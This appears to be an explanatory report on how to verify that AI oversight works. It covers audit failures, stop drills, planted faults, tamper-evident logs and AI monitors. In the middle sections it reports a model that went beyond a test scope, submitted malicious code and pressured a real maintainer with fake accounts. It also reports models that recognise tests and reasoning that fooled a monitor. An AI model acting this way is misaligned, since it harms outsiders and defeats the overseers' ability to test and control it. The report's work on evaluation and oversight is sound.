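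Random selection avoids the problem of self-selection. California's workplace-safety regulator chose some firms in hazardous industries for inspection at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had also been eligible. Their 2012 study found that the inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The inspectors worked for the government and could impose fines, so the result supports outside inspection more than certification by a firm the client pays.

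The studies also measure frequent harms. A 20% drop in injuries consists mostly of fewer cuts, falls and strains, and a certified workplace can achieve it even if auditors missed a locked door that matters once in 20 years. For the refund agent, certification might reduce everyday errors such as duplicate refunds without revealing that the stop button fails. ISO/IEC 42001 dates only from 2023, so researchers have had little time to compare the incident records of certified and uncertified companies.

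### Delve and the leaked audit drafts

Delve is a startup founded in 2023 whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other assessments. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of its clients alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, that audit firms signed them without real checks, and that the platform offered customers ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

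Both sides agree that someone obtained Delve's internal spreadsheet for tracking audits. DeepDelver analysed 575 reports and forms linked to it. Of these, 494 were SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. DeepDelver says 493 of them had nearly the same text.

IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes "nearly identical boilerplate language" in 493 of the 494 reports. DeepDelver got that figure by searching for one sentence about security software, which appeared in 493 files. Two other stock sentences appeared in 492 and 493. The search shows that almost all the reports shared some text, but not that they were identical throughout. The sentences came from the section where a company describes its own systems. Delve attributes the similarities to standard templates, and a company could use a template for this section and still have an honest audit.

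The auditors' test results are harder to explain this way, because the auditor has to reach them independently. DeepDelver found 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of operation. The stated reason for not testing certain controls was the same in all 259, namely that the event that would have triggered the control had not happened. According to the reports, no client had reported a security incident, made significant changes to key staff or lost a customer. Even if each client had a 99% chance of going three months without a significant staff change, the chance that all 259 did would be about 7% (0.99^259). With a more realistic 90%, it would be about one in a trillion. Both figures assume that the clients are independent.

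The standard text would have an innocent explanation if these were unfinished drafts and the auditors later replaced it. DeepDelver disputes this, saying it compared drafts with final reports for companies including Ziina and found no difference except the auditor's signature. But DeepDelver is anonymous and selected the examples, so the comparison may not be accurate or typical.

Delve denies the central allegations. It says that it does not issue audit reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* (Kaushik), the company's chief executive describes the leak as part of a targeted cyberattack and says the posts mix fabricated claims with data taken out of context. He also concedes that Delve grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered its customers free repeat audits,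 removed some firms from its network of auditors and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". The last measure implies that such automation existed, but it does not show that the automation wrote any audit conclusions.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the startup accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named several clients that were moving to competitors. These business decisions don't establish that the audit reports were false. The wider profession is also paying attention to SOC 2 quality. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance for accountants who review other firms' work, prompted by the growing volume of SOC 2 engagements.

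Whatever the truth about Delve, a customer who read only one of these reports would have had little reason to be suspicious. A statement that no security incident occurred in three months looks suspicious only beside 258 others with the same word missing. An individual buyer can't make that comparison, but an accreditation body or professional institute that collected reports could make it in minutes with ordinary text-matching software. AIUC, which issues every AIUC-1 certificate, could do the same with its auditors' reports, although it would be investigating its own scheme.

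### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but there is little public evidence of these audits. For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5% of the total, and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13.

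The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some used no automated tool. Others may have decided that their tool fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The employer makes that decision itself and does not have to publish it, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

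The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The auditors re-examined 32 companies that the department had reviewed and, as in Gujarat, the second check produced a very different result. They found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller did not rule that any of these companies had broken the law.

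DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews and problems handling complaints. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that posts nothing is harder to catch than one that posts an unflattering audit, which the city and rejected applicants can act on. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) also lists limited proactive enforcement among the findings and reports that the department committed to adopting most of the recommendations.

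Even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would leave a gap, because of what auditors must calculate. The main result is an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool's rankings predict job performance.

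### Telling fraud, weak incentives and wrong questions apart

These failures need different remedies, and a repeat check by someone with no stake in the result can help to distinguish them. In Gujarat, the second reading differed from the first, which suggested that the auditors had not measured honestly. The same audit firms did better under the reformed system, so the incentives were the main cause. Hiring new auditors on the old terms would probably have achieved little.

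When a client deceives an auditor, repeating the same check may fail in the same way. A second auditor who made an appointment with PIP would have seen the same tidy factory. Detecting the deception takes an unannounced visit or a source that the client doesn't expect the auditor to consult. If DeepDelver's allegations were true, better evidence wouldn't help, because the person signing the report never looks at it. Someone above the auditor would have to check the working papers and withdraw the auditor's right to sign.

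An honest audit that checks the wrong thing can still give the same result every time it is repeated. A second accountant who recalculated a hiring tool's impact ratios would get the same numbers, but would learn nothing about whether recruiters read the applications. TÜV Rheinland's audits had a similar flaw, in addition to the problem of PIP's fraud. EU law at the time allowed a notified body to approve the quality system without examining an implant.

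For AI agents, this kind of failure may be the hardest to correct, because nobody involved has done anything wrong. Correcting it would take a different requirement, one that made the retailer show how often its employees reject refunds they should reject. Random assignment, better pay and repeat checks would not help an accountant whose sample of approval records cannot show whether anyone read the requests.

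## What would show that oversight works in operation?

A tester can measure how often employees reject wrongful refunds by sending them some to review, but not by rereading approval records. Similar tests exist for stop buttons, logs and monitoring software. How much these tests prove depends on whether the agent behaves the same way in a test as at work, and on how much the company lets an outsider see. Outside examinations of the most advanced models in 2026 produced evidence on both points.

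### An assessor's own test goes wrong

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how advanced models could contribute to a cyberattack. In July 2026 it asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models.

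AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). AISI's security staff discovered it when they noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, and contained it within about an hour.

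*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the worst run in a simulator with no internet access. An agent on a long task works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 30%. A company would also normally put such a restriction in the agent's main instructions, not in a summary.

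The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked the model about its situation. With about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five of the six other models also attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, though, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

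Assessors therefore have reason not to treat an interview with an agent as a test of its behavior. The refund agent may correctly answer that it must never pay $250 without approval, and still pay that amount without approval halfway through a long conversation.

### Agents that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off, and recorded how often each model tried to attack an outsider.

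| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given in other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
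| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect score in the last row might not hold where an attack is easier. The model never attempted delivery, but mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected them.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for the Anthropic models that followed it came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. The newer models were much more likely to reason that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it may have behaved worse than it would have with real ones.

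The same uncertainty affects any conformance test of an agent. Suppose the refund agent passes 900 independent trials, which supports an upper bound of 0.33% on its failure rate. If it recognised 90% of them as tests and was more careful in those, only the other 90 trials are evidence about ordinary work, and the bound rises to about 3.3%. An assessor who doesn't know which trials the agent recognised cannot calculate the bound. Searching the agent's written reasoning for suspicions may not identify all of those trials. When Mythos 5 was asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned an alignment test, although the question itself may have prompted some of them.

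An assessor can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by using real customers' messages, the agent's normal tools and a normal workload, or by mixing test cases into live traffic. Placing the control outside the model also helps. If the payment system itself holds every request above $200, the assessor can test that hold with ordinary software, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the test.

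### What access adds to reading

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared a company's published report directly with the data behind it. The comparison was about the pace of research, not human oversight, but an assessor of oversight faces the same choice between reading a company's account and looking at its data.

Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company expressed more doubt in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which was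 correct for that indicator but would also have been correct for 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

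Reading a report can, on its own, still expose weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey on model use. Flaws like these are visible in a report's own argument, unlike the 1.97 figure.

METR's access also had limits. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also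 dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR had no power to require the check.

Redaction can be lighter than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies removed information that was important to its conclusions.

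### Timing a stop drill

FedScoop's commentary *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues that a completed assessment cannot establish whether current defences and response procedures will work together. A drill comes closer to showing this. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Few claims about oversight include a number, and an assessor could check this one by timing how long the output takes to stop.

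The assessor would first define what to time, perhaps the interval from when an authorised employee sends the halt order to when the last machine working on the job produces its last output. The end time should come from a record that the halt system does not write, such as network traffic. The assessor, not OpenAI, would then choose which jobs to halt from a complete list of those running, and when to halt them, including at night and during busy hours.

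The result should include the slowest halt as well as the average. If nineteen halts take 10 seconds each and one takes five minutes, the average is still only 24.5 seconds, which is under 35. The number of drills also matters. If 59 randomly timed drills all finish within 35 seconds, the assessor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of halts would, because 0.95^59 is about 4.8%. To be equally confident that at least 99% would, the assessor needs about 299 such drills. Interrupting large training runs that often would be expensive, so OpenAI might offer smaller jobs instead. The assessor would then have to state in the report that nobody had tested the largest ones.

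Even a confirmed stop time of 35 seconds covers only part of an emergency. Stopping a model's output does not necessarily stop a program the agent has already started, and it does not recover money already sent. The timing also starts only once someone has noticed a problem and decided to act. If the refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day, it takes about four in 35 seconds, but more than 4,000 if the supervisor notices the fault ten hours later, at the daily log review. A more informative drill would begin with a staged fault and measure the time until the last unwanted payment. It would also show whether the employee on duty at 3 a.m. knows how to order a stop and has the authority to do so.

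### Planting faults to measure what reviewers catch

Airport security software routinely inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Similarly, planting faulty requests among those an AI agent sends for approval can measure how often human reviewers catch them.

An assessor might write 40 refund requests that an employee should reject and mix them into the queue over three months without telling the supervisor when. The payment system blocks every planted request in case someone approves it. If employees reject 30, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. With 400 planted requests and 300 rejections, the interval narrows to about 71% to 79%. The assessor also has to count the legitimate requests that employees reject, because employees who rejected everything would catch every planted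 request.

The catch rate then gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. Suppose the employees also rejected 15 real wrongful requests in those three months. If they catch 75% of such requests, there were probably about 20 in total, which means about five customers received money they were not owed.

The estimate assumes that real wrongful requests are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is hard to show. Tests of AI monitors (software that reviews an agent's actions and flags harmful ones) have the same problem. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that a single monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated the attacks. A retailer could base its planted requests on wrongful refunds it has paid, and report separate catch rates for requests that are easy and difficult to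 spot.

What a planted fault tests depends on where the assessor plants it. A request placed directly in the approval queue tests only the employees, while a message sent through the customer chat tests the agent first and reaches the employees only if the agent passes it on. The desk never sees refunds below $200, so for those the assessor could add a wrongful $150 refund to the supervisor's daily review list and see whether anyone asks about it.

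### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Drills and planted faults test oversight only at chosen times. For the rest of the year, an assessor relies on logs and needs to know whether anyone could have changed them.

Protection starts with a digest, a short code that software calculates from data and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Cruder comparisons can miss changes. In a register of public web addresses cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, 294 of the 298 pages that changed between observations kept the same length, so a check of file size would have missed them.

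Suppose the refund agent's software calculates a digest of the log every hour and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the digest and that the log still matches it. An intruder without the secret key therefore can't change the signed log undetected, but the retailer could still delete an embarrassing entry, calculate a new digest and sign that.

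To close this gap, the software also sends the digest each hour to an outside witness, an independent organisation that stores it with the time. If someone in June deletes the record of a $250 payment made in March, the log will no longer match the digest the witness has held since March. The witness never needs to see the log. A Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until one remains, also lets the retailer prove that a payment was in a log of 10,000 entries by revealing only that entry and about 14 digests, so other customers' details stay private.

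A witnessed log can still be wrong or incomplete. Anyone who controls the software can change an entry before the hourly digest goes out. An entry may also be false or missing from the start, as in the harness logs that Dai and colleagues examined. Software can write its records inside protected hardware that lets outsiders confirm which program is running. This makes false entries harder to create, but the assessor must then trust the hardware, and the program may still fail to record a payment made by another route.

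### Monitoring between assessments

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) describe AI monitors as now the main way AI companies oversee the agents they use internally. These monitors are often built from the company's own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and can be trusted. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

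Coverage would be the easiest of these claims to check at the retailer. The assessor could compare the payment processor's list of refunds with the list of refunds the monitor had reviewed, and look for any that appear only on the processor's list.

Showing that a monitor detects misbehaviour is harder if the monitor judges an agent by its explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's poor arguments about the maintainer all supported the conclusion that let it continue the task. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour because its reasoning presented its actions as acceptable. A monitor for refunds should therefore compare each payment with the order, the customer's history and the approval record, whatever justification the agent supplies.

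Adding more monitors of the same kind has limited value. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions, an agent and an auditing agent from the same model family both miss 9% of all faults for a shared reason, and more copies of the auditing agent would miss those faults too. With a single checker whose misses were independent of the agent's, only about 1% of faults would escape both, even if each still missed 10%. Full independence is an optimistic assumption, since some cases are difficult for any checker.

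An assessment also becomes outdated when the system changes. The retailer may not notice, because a model supplier can update a model without anyone at the retailer touching the agent. Levy and Berger suggest a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that must hold before anyone relies on the agent. For the refund agent, the list might require that:

- the payment system holds a trial request for $250
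- the stop switch cuts every connection to the payment system
- each trial action appears in the log
- the approval desk has a named owner who still works there
- the agent reaches the expected decision on a fixed set of past requests.

Software could run most of these checks every night and after any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, and suspend payments if a check fails. With only AIUC-1's quarterly retests, a new model could go untested for almost three months. Frequent checks cost money and produce false alarms, so Levy and Berger would check more important agents more often. They also point out that an AI checker can degrade when its model changes, so it needs regular tests with known answers.

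A new model also calls for a new round of planted faults, because employees who have learned to spot the old model's typical mistakes may overlook different ones.

### The American key practices

On 20 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which recommends several of these methods. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the guidance may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

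The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the scope of the agent's task or ensuring human oversight. An incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. Examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so it would be an incident if the refund agent found a way to pay $5,000 without approval. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. If the payment system blocked the refund agent's attempt, that could be a near-miss.

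"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed. If a customer hides instructions in a photographed receipt and the agent obeys them, the agencies would not treat the agent as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also covers only what agents do, so the retailer could truthfully report no control incidents even if its employees approved every request without reading it.

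The fourth practice is to validate and secure monitors, which includes checking that monitoring is reliable. Elsewhere the agencies recommend testing control measures before using them, running drills, building mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", and verifying containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. They set no time limit for "rapidly", so an assessor could ask to see the results of a drill but would need the company's own target to decide whether the response was fast enough.

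NSA (2026) "strongly encourage[s]" every organisation using this technology to adopt all ten practices, but they are voluntary, and adopting them does not lead to a certificate. More detailed guidance may follow, as NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

### Who should appoint and pay the assessor?

In each of these tests, the assessor makes choices that affect the result, such as how difficult to make the planted requests or which jobs to halt. An assessor who depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to make the tests easier to pass.

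Most American bills on independent verification organisations would have developers choose and pay a licensed verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* surveys these plans. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. A Connecticut law enacted in the spring creates a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. Supporters such as the scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency does, and that competition keeps them good at their work.

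However, verifiers that compete for customers have an incentive to give them what they want. The refund vendor, if it can choose its verifier, will be tempted to pick one that plants easy requests over one that plants difficult ones. The government can threaten to withdraw a verifier's licence, but the threat is credible only if someone rechecks a share of each verifier's work.

A regulator could instead assign the assessor and pay it from a fund that every developer contributes to. Assessors would then gain no repeat business by being lenient. The Gujarat trial gives this approach the best experimental support, although assignment was only one of its four changes. The regulator would need enough expertise to match assessors to systems. With only five licensed firms, as in Connecticut, several might be unsuitable because they had already advised the developer or worked for a competitor.

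AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, for much the same reason that AIUC's founders give: an insurer that misjudges an agent loses its own money. Suppose an insurer expects a 3% chance each year of a $10 million claim against the refund vendor, an average cost of $300,000 a year. If thorough testing showed that the chance was only 1%, the average cost would fall to $100,000. Testing could therefore be worth up to $200,000 a year to the insurer, which would have no reason to accept a sham test. Developers would still choose their insurers, but an insurer that attracted customers by asking easy questions would eventually lose money on claims.

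The argument works best for frequent losses of moderate size, like wrongful refunds. An insurer has no claims history for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, and the damage could far exceed the policy's limit or the insurer's ability to pay. For those models, assignment by a regulator seems the better option.

Changing who pays assessors would not be enough without a right of access. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the work. METR still noted, according to Bot Mutiny, that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A law could require developers to give an assessor access and prevent them from cancelling a planned check.

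### Cost, secrecy and scarce assessors

Reviews that require deep access take a lot of labor. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about 138 working days in total. The main stage of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit typically takes three to nine working days. Few companies that run a refund agent could justify as much work as METR did, but testing the agent's oversight doesn't require it. If the retailer's employees spend three minutes on each of 40 planted requests, the test takes two hours of their time. A stop drill on a copy of the system might take an afternoon.

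The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold details from the public than from an assessor. A detailed public account of how an agent got past a control could help a future attacker. In their parallel investigations, AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers on each side analyse the full transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted ones. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. A second assessor with the same access can catch mistakes that the public cannot check for. The refund agent's vendor could publish the number of planted faults, the catch rate and the longest time taken to halt the agent without revealing how the tests worked.

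The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem, because developers and assessors recruit from the same small group. During the assessment of Anthropic, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job there and received an offer. The person declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work. A waiting period before assessors may join a company they have examined would reduce such conflicts, but it could discourage people from becoming assessors.

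Some of the work does not need scarce experts. An ordinary auditor can conduct a stop drill with a clock and a list of running jobs, and can check a log against a witnessed digest with standard software. Designing trials that an advanced model won't recognise as tests, or planted faults that resemble its real mistakes, requires people who understand the model. A scheme would waste their time by having them review policy documents.
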